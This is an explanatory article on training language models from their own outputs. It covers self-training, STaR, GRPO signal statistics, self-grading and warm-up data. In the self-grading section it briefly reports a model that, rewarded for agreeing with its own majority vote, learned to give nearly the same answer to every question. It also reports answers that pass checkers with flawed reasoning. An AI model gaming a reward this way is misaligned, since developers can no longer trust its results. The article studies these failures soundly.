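# Bootstrapping a policy from an imperfect start: how much initial quality matters

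## What bootstrapping a policy means and why the start matters

Bootstrapping a policy means training a model on data that it or an earlier version of it produced. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action. Given a maths question, the model might give one answer a probability of 5% and another 60%. Sampling from the model means drawing answers with those probabilities.

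Developers can change a language model's policy in several ways after its initial training on large bodies of text. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model worked examples and makes it more likely to produce similar text. Preference training uses people's judgments about which of the model's answers are better to make the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning has the model try answers, gives each attempt a numerical reward, and makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward can come from an automatic test of correctness, an approach that *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes as a scalable alternative to human feedback.

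Fine-tuning needs good examples, which take people time and money to write. The model could write its own, but writing good ones seems to require a policy that is already good, and if we had that we would not need the training.

The usual way around this is a loop. The current policy generates answers to a batch of questions, and a filter selects some of them or a scoring rule ranks them. Training makes the selected answers more likely, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Each pass is called a round, and the starting policy is the model before the first round. Selection can use a checker, a source of correctness judgments outside the policy (known answers, unit tests, a proof assistant), or self-grading, which uses the policy's own votes or confidence.

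The choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning matters less here than one might expect. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update in the simplest form of reinforcement learning. The update then amounts to fine-tuning on the correct answers, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR*. Many algorithms also subtract the average reward, which makes wrong answers less likely whenever another answer in the batch is right. If every answer in the batch is wrong, the average is also 0 and the policy learns nothing.

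### Earlier versions of the loop

The idea predates language models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. The machine converges to the optimal detector if a teacher labels its examples. Scudder found that if it learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to the optimal detector but does almost as well in any practical case.

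Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used the loop to decide which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence contains. For "plant" he had 7,538 occurrences and no labels. He picked two seed words, "life" for the living kind and "manufacturing" for the factory kind, and labelled the 188 sentences (about 2%) that contained either one. He trained a classifier on these to learn which other nearby words go with each sense. He then applied it to the remaining sentences, added to the training set those it classified with high probability, and repeated the process.

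Yarowsky also varied the seeds, so his paper is an early measurement of how much the start matters. Over twelve words, average accuracy was 90.6% with two seed words each, 94.8% with seeds from dictionary definitions, and 95.5% with seeds that a person had quickly sorted by hand. Supervised training on hand-labelled text gave 96.1%. For most words, a crude start lowered accuracy by a few points. The drop was much larger for "sake" (benefit or drink), where accuracy was 59.6% with two seed words and 95.8% with dictionary seeds. The more common sense accounts for 82.8% of the occurrences, so the classifier trained from two seed words did worse than always guessing that sense.

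The other words recovered for two reasons. Yarowsky kept a sentence in the training set only while the classifier's probability for its label stayed above a threshold, so later evidence could remove an early mistake. Most sentences also contain more than one clue to the sense. He warned, however, that a strong clue can remain associated with the wrong sense, and he periodically widened the window of surrounding words and randomly varied the threshold to correct such errors.

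Machine-learning researchers call these methods self-training and call the labels that the classifier assigns pseudo-labels. Lee's *Pseudo-Label* presents a very simple version for deep neural networks, which treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true one. Such methods need the selection step to work. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Training* that a classifier that pseudo-labels all the data in the first round and retrains on it performs identically to the initial classifier.

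Selecting pseudo-labels by confidence can also fail because the model over-fits to its own wrong labels, a problem called confirmation bias. In the experiments of *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels fell non-linearly as the number of true labels shrank, so the bias set in abruptly. *Approximately Bayes-Optimal Pseudo Label Selection* (2023) reports that self-training works best when the labelled data already let the model learn well but leave it room to improve. Below that point, the worse the initial model, the harder it is to pick out the pseudo-labels worth keeping.

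A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels that includes the right one, whereas a language model has to compose its answer and may never produce the right one.

Strong moves in board games pose the same difficulty, and researchers found a way to search for them. Anthony and colleagues called their method expert iteration and tested it on Hex, where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A slower tree search, the expert, looks ahead from each position and picks a move. The network learns to imitate the search's moves, and the search then uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine. In one test, a search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance, while doubling the number of simulations instead won only 56%. AlphaGo Zero, the Go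 program, used the same kind of search with self-play. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes expert iteration as its starting point for work on language models.

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They showed GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, about ten questions with written-out reasoning and had it reason through thousands more. They kept the attempts whose final answer matched the known one, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated until accuracy levelled off. Accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 68.8% on a five-way multiple-choice test of common sense, and from 3.1% to 10.1% on grade-school word problems. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reduces the core idea to sampling and verification, and most later methods for checkable questions use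 both.

STaR also reports that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, was too weak to bootstrap even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude that the first round succeeds only if the prompted model already does better than chance.

### The jobs of the starting policy

"The start was too weak" can mean different things, because a starting policy may do up to three jobs.

It always supplies the data. In the first round every candidate answer comes from the starting policy, and later rounds draw on its successors.

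The starting policy may also influence later updates directly. In STaR, each round trains the original model afresh on the newest data to avoid overfitting, so the original weights affect every later round as directly as the first. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the learner's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, commonly the starting one.

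The policy may also grade the answers. STaR instead checks them against the known answers in the data set. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question, took the most common one as correct, and rewarded agreement with it. Their model improved for a while, but on one large set of competition problems its accuracy then collapsed, as it learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question.

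A policy can be good enough for one job and hopeless at another, so it helps to consider the jobs separately. A model that answers correctly one time in twenty can still supply usable answers if a checker filters them, since more sampling makes up for the low rate. Using the same model as a grader is dangerous, and more sampling makes the problem worse.

### One question, four loops

The circularity comes down to one fact: selection can only choose among answers that the policy generated. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, write out what a round does in the ideal case, with unlimited samples and a training step that fits them perfectly. For question q and answer a,

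$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\cdot \mathbf{1}[a \text{ passes the filter}]}{\alpha(q)}$$

where the indicator is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 otherwise, and α(q) is the acceptance rate, the share of generated answers that pass. Rejected answers drop to zero and the accepted ones scale up to fill the space. Two accepted answers keep their old ratio, so if a clumsy correct solution was four times as likely as an elegant one, it still is. And an answer with probability zero stays at zero.

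Take a policy that gives the correct answer A a probability of 0.05, the wrong answer B 0.60 and the wrong answer C 0.35. Let it draw 20 answers per round, and suppose that training reproduces the selected answers exactly. (Real fine-tuning is less abrupt, but the direction is the same.)

With no filter, A's expected share after the round is still 0.05. But a batch of 20 contains no A 36% of the time, and a policy that copied such a batch would lose A for good. If the copying continues for long enough, this sampling drift leaves a single answer with all the probability. The chance that this answer is A is 5%, the same as its starting share.

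A perfect checker discards B and C. The chance that 20 draws include at least one A is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they do, only A enters the training set, and training moves all the probability mass to A. Otherwise the round yields no training data, the policy does not change, and another 20 draws have the same 64% chance. A 95% chance in a single round would take 59 draws.

If a majority vote replaces the checker, a typical batch has twelve Bs, seven Cs and one A, so B wins. C wins in about one batch in ten, and larger batches make B more likely to win. Training on B moves all the probability mass to it. This is hard to undo, because even a perfect checker introduced afterwards would find no A to accept. If A had started at 0.60 and B at 0.05, the same vote would usually have selected A without a checker.

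Finally, if A starts at zero probability, no filter helps. The unfiltered loop cannot produce A, so the vote cannot select it and the checker rejects every sample.

Liu and colleagues set this last case aside because a language model can in principle give some probability to any reasonable text, including a correct solution. That is mathematically fair, but in practice a probability of one in a million is hard to tell from zero. Twenty draws will almost certainly miss the answer, and a million draws will all miss it 37% of the time. The important quantity is the policy's coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to the answers that training should make common. The usual estimate of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct.

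Liu and colleagues argue against the ideal formula by pointing out that it implies one round, with unlimited samples and a perfect checker, would make any policy with a nonzero chance of A always produce A, so the quality of the start wouldn't matter. Nobody observes this. The start matters because samples are finite. A better policy gets more answers past the filter, so it has more data to train on and does better in the next round, while a poor one has little to learn from.

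### What can break the circle

As the example shows, an outside checker helps by adding information the policy lacks about which answers are right, but it doesn't supply new answers. Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning unexamined. A blind guess on a five-way multiple-choice question passes 20% of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions let through many poor rationales.

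Exploration produces a wider range of candidates. Tree search can find strong sequences of moves far from anything the current network would play, which let expert iteration learn Hex from scratch. But Hex has simple rules and a clear winner, and it takes little compute to simulate. For language, the easy substitute is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes the samples more random. In STaR, this produced more answers that were correct but rested on incorrect reasoning, and models trained on them performed consistently worse.

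When a model gets no hard tasks right, easier ones can still supply correct answers to train on. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and close to zero on longer sums. Trained on its correct answers, it improved in stages, getting better at each length of sum once it could handle the next shorter length. Liu and colleagues prove that ordering tasks from easy to hard gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture under certain conditions, which include a moderate gap in difficulty between neighbouring levels.

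Outside data can put the missing answer in the pool directly. Warm-up data does this before the loop begins, when the model is fine-tuned on demonstrations. STaR uses a less demanding method during the loop. When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, then deleted the hint from the training example. With hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after sixteen rounds. The benefit varied widely by task. Hints raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but on the word problems, where they contributed only 0.5% of the training questions, accuracy rose from 10.1% to 10.7%.

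The last way for a model to learn a question it never gets right is to generalise from other questions. The A/B/C example is too pessimistic here because it treats each question as a separate table of probabilities. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can raise the probability of A on another that the model has never got right. After Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums to the training mix, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit additions, though it had never seen sums that long in training. Yarowsky's classifier shows the same thing on a small scale. By the end, "plant growth" and "car" had replaced "life" and "manufacturing" at the top of its list of clues for "plant". Errors can spread the same way, and Amini and colleagues report wrong pseudo-labels that snowball as one of self-training's main problems.

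## Measuring whether the starting policy is good enough

A developer can test the starting policy before the first round, using a small fraction of the compute that a failed training run would use. If a checker will select the answers, the test should measure whether the policy produces correct ones often enough to train on. If the policy will also grade, the test should measure whether it accepts its own correct answers more often than its wrong ones.

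The starting policy should be tested before training because a run that can't succeed is hard to recognise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that training on a task the model never gets right looks the same as a slow start. The reward stays at zero, and waiting longer doesn't help.

### How often a correct answer turns up

Take one question that the policy answers correctly with probability p. A set of k independent samples is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

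$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For a set of questions, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the questions, and pass@1 is ordinary sampled accuracy.

Average accuracy can be badly misleading here. Suppose one policy solves every question 10% of the time, while another always solves a tenth of the questions and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. With 64 samples per question, the first policy's pass@64 is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%, and the second policy's is still 10%. A checker can collect correct answers to almost every question from the first policy. From the second it gets correct answers only to questions that the policy has already mastered. (This is also why we have to apply the formula to each question before averaging. Putting the average accuracy of 10% into it would give 99.9% for both policies.)

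In practice the developer doesn't know p, and has to draw n answers to each question and count the correct ones, c. Substituting c/n for p in the formula gives a value that is too low on average. The standard estimate is instead the chance that k answers, picked at random from the n without replacement, include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of 128 samples is correct, the unbiased estimator puts pass@64 at 50%, because half of all possible picks of 64 contain that sample. Substituting 1/128 for p, the chance that a single sample is correct, in 1 − (1 − p)^64 gives 39%. A count of zero also leaves p uncertain, because a question with p = 2.3% produces no correct answer in 128 samples about one time in twenty.

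The samples should come from the training questions, at the temperature that training will use. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, point out that accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, can misrepresent the answers it will sample at temperature one. The questions also need answers that are hard to guess, because blind guessing on five-way multiple choice has a pass@16 of 97%.

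### Groups of answers that teach nothing

Some kinds of reinforcement learning need more than an occasional correct answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training on checkable questions, scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out the steps. The policy generates a group of G answers, commonly 8 or 16, and the checker gives each one a reward R of 1 or 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

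$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 3.87, and each wrong one gets −0.26.

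If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a group without a signal is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G independent samples contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)^G. For G = 16, this is 85% at p = 0.01 and 98% at p = 0.001. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) samples, or roughly 3/p when p is small. At p = 0.001, that is about 3,000 samples, or 187 groups of 16, for one question.

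| Chance p of a correct answer | Pass@64 | Groups of 16 without a signal | Samples for a 95% chance of one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 19% | 29 |
| 5% | 96% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 98% | 2,995 |

Even a group with both right and wrong answers can give a weak training signal. Bay and Yearick prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the size of a question's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when the answers split evenly between right and wrong. For a question that the policy solves half the time, the expected update from a group of 11 answers is 95% of the update from a very large group. For a question that it solves 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 answers, and a group of eight gives only about half of the large-group update. A developer who uses the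 same group size for every question therefore gets the least from the hard ones.

Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems from the Big-Math dataset. With groups of eight, 44% of groups gave no training signal because their answers were all correct or all wrong. A developer should count these two cases separately. A question whose answers are all correct is too easy and can be dropped, but if they are all wrong, the policy needs more samples, easier questions or warm-up data.

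All this describes standard GRPO. One variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and samples replacements. At p = 0.001, it would discard 98% of groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another variant, RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's uncertainty at each token to build a nonzero advantage. The policy can then learn from these groups, but the advantage doesn't identify the correct answer.

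Checker errors can make a poor starting policy look good enough. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that if a checker reverses each verdict independently with 2% probability, a group of eight correct answers gets mixed verdicts 15% of the time. If the checker wrongly rejects one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47, and training pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

The same error rate distorts pass@k more when correct answers are rare. Suppose p is 0.001 and the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones. It then accepts about 2.1% of all answers, and fewer than one in twenty of those are correct. Measured pass@64 would be 74%, but the true value is 6%. At very low success rates, a person needs to read some of the accepted answers before anyone relies on the measured pass@k.

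### What the published cut-offs rest on

Some evidence suggests that these measurements predict how much a model will gain. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a strong correlation (R² = 0.91) between a three-billion-parameter Llama model's initial pass@12 on categories of medical calculation and its later improvement in each category. Categories with a low initial pass@12 gained little. On one task, pass@12 was only 3.42%. A warm-up before reinforcement learning made a large difference on dosage questions, where accuracy ended more than 70 points above the original model's. Because these results come from one small model in one domain, they are better evidence for the ranking of categories than for any particular cut-off.

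A developer might refuse to start reinforcement learning when pass@1 is below 5%. The best support for this rule is Aphale and Liu's calculation of the success rate below which more than half of all groups carry no signal. They put it at 8.3% for groups of eight, and the same calculation gives 4.2% for groups of 16 and 1.1% for groups of 64. A 5% cut-off is therefore about right for groups of 16, and the developer can lower it by using larger groups.

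The calculation also applies to a single question, whereas pass@1 averages over many. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, treats a policy with a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 60% as an ideal candidate for reinforcement learning. If every question had a success rate of 5%, pass@64 would be 96%, so the policy's success rate on many questions must be well below 5%, though there are still plenty that it solves occasionally.

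Roitman recommends further training first if pass@64 is less than 1.5 times pass@1. This rule applies to a policy that always solves the same tenth of the questions and never solves the rest, since its ratio is exactly 1. But it also applies to any policy with a pass@1 of 90%, whose ratio can't exceed 1.11, so it makes sense only for policies with a low initial pass@1.

Another rule is to train on questions that the policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Roitman lists this filter as a remedy for runs that show no improvement after 5,000 steps. *DRIFT* (2026) derives the band by requiring at least 80% of groups to be mixed. With groups of eight, the share is at least 83.2% throughout the band, but it drops to 57% at a success rate of 10%. The band depends on the group size and the chosen 80% target. With groups of 16, a question that the policy solves 11% of the time would also qualify.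 The derivation doesn't measure how much the policy learns from a mixed group, so the range of starting accuracies in which rounds help has to be found by experiment.

Aphale and Liu's experiment is a good reason not to choose a starting policy by pass@1 alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each version the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. Longer fine-tuning raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning from 15.1% to 18.7%, but it lowered the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning from 80.6% to 48.1%. Measuring pass@64 would not have revealed the problem, because it was between 89.7% and 93.2% for every version.

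The warning sign was a drop in entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell by almost half between the shortest and longest fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu argue that the longer-trained versions produced such similar answers that their groups tended to be all correct or all wrong. In the longest-trained version, pass@1 dropped to 2% by step 200. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight are all wrong and so carry no signal.

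I would not read too much into the size of the effect, because the evaluation used only 40 problems. In a separate measurement after training, with more samples, the difference in pass@10 was much smaller, 59.7% against 55.3%. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with a pass@1 of at least 35% and did not show this reversal.

### Whether the policy can grade its own answers

The test for self-grading is whether filtering by the policy's own judgments raises accuracy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the rise the generation-verification gap. Let f be the policy that generates answers and g the model that judges them, and let w(x, y) be the weight that g's judgment gives to answer y to question x (1 to keep it and 0 to discard it, in the simplest case). Filtering produces a new distribution over answers,

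$$f_w(y\mid x)\propto f(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

and the gap is the difference in average accuracy J:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_w)-J(f)$$

For self-grading, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a policy is correct 5% of the time and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Filtering keeps 4% of all answers as correct and 38% as wrong, so accuracy among the kept answers is 4/42, or 9.5%, a gap of 4.5 percentage points over the unfiltered accuracy. The gap would be zero if the policy accepted correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepted wrong answers more often. A positive gap is a weak guarantee, since more than 90% of the selected data in this example is still wrong.

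A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain by the room left for improvement (1 minus the original accuracy), then average over questions.

Song and colleagues measured both quantities on base models, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model generated 128 answers per question and judged every answer once. In one method, the model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" served as the score. In another, it reasoned briefly before giving a score from 1 to 10. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a harder set. They also tried trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset and four-by-four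 sudoku puzzles.

The results for the four Qwen-2 models depend heavily on the task. All values are percentages, and the gaps on Natural Questions and sudoku are absolute.

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | GSM8K relative gap | Natural Questions gap | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
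| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, though some of their results show gains. Their examples are Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, which solved between 11% and 26% of the GSM8K problems but showed no positive gap under nearly all judging methods. Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points and Llama-2 gained 2.2 when the filter kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" for each question. Qwen-2 lost 6.6 points when the filter instead kept every answer whose probability exceeded 0.8.

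Larger models were also sensitive to the method. Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion parameters lost 5.6 points when the filter kept its highest-probability answers, and gained 1.7 points when the model reasoned before scoring. A developer therefore needs to measure the gap with the exact prompt and threshold that training will use.

For some judging methods, including scoring after reasoning, Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, and they conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation. The table above shows this trend in the relative gap but nothing similar in the absolute gap. The growth isn't perfectly steady. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap fell from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion before rising again. Some instruction-trained models, which developers often use as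 starting policies, did not show the trend. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes at which self-grading began to work are a poor guide to current models.

More surprisingly, only some of the largest models benefited on sudoku, even though checking a completed grid is much easier in principle than filling one in. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters nearly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but Llama-3 with 70 billion gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data included many examples of people checking maths solutions but few of anyone checking a sudoku. Whether a model benefits depends on whether that particular model can do the checking, however easy the task seems.

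On trivia, the gap was under one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues propose that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so judging an answer adds little to producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report results in *The Future of Facts* that seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned two sizes of model from each of four open families on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a true statement of a fact before they could produce the fact. Later training on unrelated facts damaged production much more than recognition.

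Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct final score 50% of the time. When asked to verify a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it could filter its own answers at those rates, 87% of the ones it kept would be correct, 37 points higher than without filtering.

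But the false scores came from the researchers, whereas a policy that grades itself has to reject its own mistakes, which it already finds plausible. There is evidence that plausible errors are harder to catch. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. In the experiments with invented facts, models that had learned a changed answer often accepted both the old and new answers.

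The two papers can therefore both be right. Davidson and colleagues mainly measured how well a model judges statements from a user, while Song and colleagues measured how well it sorts its own answers. The papers also used different models and judging methods. Davidson and colleagues told their models to reason first, while the trivia test used only the probability of "Correct". Davidson and colleagues did not test whether their models could improve by choosing among their own repeated samples, so their results do not show that self-grading on factual questions would work in training.

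## Choosing warm-up data

Warming up on demonstrations can raise a weak starting policy's success rate, but it can also narrow the range of answers the policy tries later. The developer has to decide whether to warm up at all, whose demonstrations to use, how many, and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to start reinforcement learning from.

### Two systems that did without a warm-up

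Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, warmed up the first version of AlphaGo by training a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games, until it predicted the player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. But AlphaGo's tree search played better when the original network suggested which moves to examine than when the copy did. Silver and colleagues think this is because people pick from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

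AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. A larger AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but began with a warm-up on human games. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

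AlphaGo Zero could do this from random weights because it also had the rules of Go, which let it simulate and score any game without error, and a tree search that found better moves than the network alone. Self-play also provides a signal from the first game, since one side wins even if both play at random, whereas a language model that fails every maths question gets no such signal.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also skipped the warm-up, but it started from a very different policy, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to this model, with automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If every question had a 15.6% success rate, only about 7% of groups of 16 answers would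 contain no correct answer, so the starting policy had plenty of correct answers to learn from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues therefore collected thousands of readable demonstrations, including R1-Zero outputs that people had cleaned up. They fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on these demonstrations and ran reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 of other kinds. Then they fine-tuned the original model again, this time on the whole set, and ran more reinforcement learning.

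The warm-up alone brought the model to 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. The first reinforcement learning stage raised this to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8%, which is 1.9 points above R1-Zero, or about half a question on a 30-question test. The warm-up made the model much more usable, but these results are little evidence that it improved the model's mathematics.

### Tasks where the raw model barely learns

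Reinforcement learning may not improve a raw model with a much lower success rate. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video model with five billion parameters to solve mazes by generating a video of an object moving to the goal. A program tracked the object and compared its path with the best one. The raw model never produced the best path on regular mazes, before or after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on demonstration videos raised the share of paths that matched the best one to 33.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.1%.

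This failure is surprising because the reward gave partial credit for each correct step from the start of the path. But the raw model made so few correct steps that this credit probably varied little within a group of eight videos. The reward also gave credit for keeping the maze's walls unchanged, which a video can earn without solving any of the maze. Partial credit helps only if the policy's attempts differ in how much of the task they solve.

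Web agents pose a similar problem. An agent may have to issue dozens of valid search commands before it gives an answer that a checker can score, so one formatting mistake can hide otherwise good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys such agents and finds that about half of the papers skip the warm-up. It highlights WebSailor, which reached much higher final performance with a modest warm-up before reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone.

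Question difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Search-R1 has no warm-up and trained partly on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches along a clear route. Li and colleagues place WebSailor's questions, which have no clear route, a level higher in difficulty, and they regard the best amount of warm-up as an open question.

### Whose demonstrations to use

A stronger model is the obvious source of warm-up data, but its success rate is a poor guide to how useful its data will be. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B as the expert for three smaller models. One test was WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy an item that meets a request. The expert succeeded 53.1% of the time and the smaller models 24.3% to 43.1%. After fine-tuning on the expert's purchases, the smaller models' success rates fell to between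 15.0% and 19.1%. They had learned to keep searching, as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy.

Copying the same expert worked well on customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. The smallest Gemma model went from 24.5% to 50.4%, and the other two also improved. A developer therefore has to test the demonstrations on the task itself.

Expert demonstrations may not show an agent how to continue after it departs from the expert's path, which is more likely to happen on long tasks. An agent with a 5% chance of departing at each step will do so at least once in 79% of 30-step episodes. To address this, Zeng and colleagues had the expert mark each wrong action in a smaller model's own attempts, explain the mistake and give a better action. They then trained the smaller model to produce the explanation and the correction, with its mistake still in the context. This raised WebShop success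 to between 58.9% and 65.3%.

Gemma 4 31B also improved when it criticised its own attempts, from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop and from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service. A policy can apparently write useful warm-up data for itself, but here the critic also received private information, such as the reference actions and the success criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld that information in the customer-service experiments, the smaller models' success rates fell by 7.5 points on average, so the private information accounted for much of the benefit.

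They then ran 300 steps of GRPO on Nemotron 3 Nano, a four-billion-parameter model, from three starting points: the raw model, the copy of the expert, and the model trained on critiques. Before reinforcement learning, these solved 47.8%, 53.3% and 60.3% of the customer-service test tasks, respectively. During reinforcement learning, the copy of the expert earned more reward than the raw model on the training tasks, but it did no better on held-out tasks. The critique-trained model finished about five points ahead of both on the held-out tasks.

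Zeng and colleagues suspect that copying taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened those patterns. This explanation is plausible because the warm-up and the reinforcement learning used the same tasks, but the experiment covers only one model and one benchmark. The problem could not have shown up in the training reward, so a developer needs to test for it on tasks that neither stage has used.

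The effect of warm-up data also depends on the subject. In *SPEAR*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 35.4% to 41.4%, more than ordinary GRPO achieved, but accuracy on common-sense questions dropped from 84.0% to 80.9%. They think the drop occurred because DeepSeek-V3.2's common-sense reasoning relies on language patterns that transfer poorly.

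### How much warm-up

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of warm-up data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on teacher solutions to some of the MATH benchmark's 7,500 training questions and used the rest for reinforcement learning. The reward combined correctness with a score for following the teacher's main steps in order. They increased the fine-tuning share in steps of ten percentage points. Final accuracy was highest at 30%, about 2,250 questions, and declined gradually beyond that.

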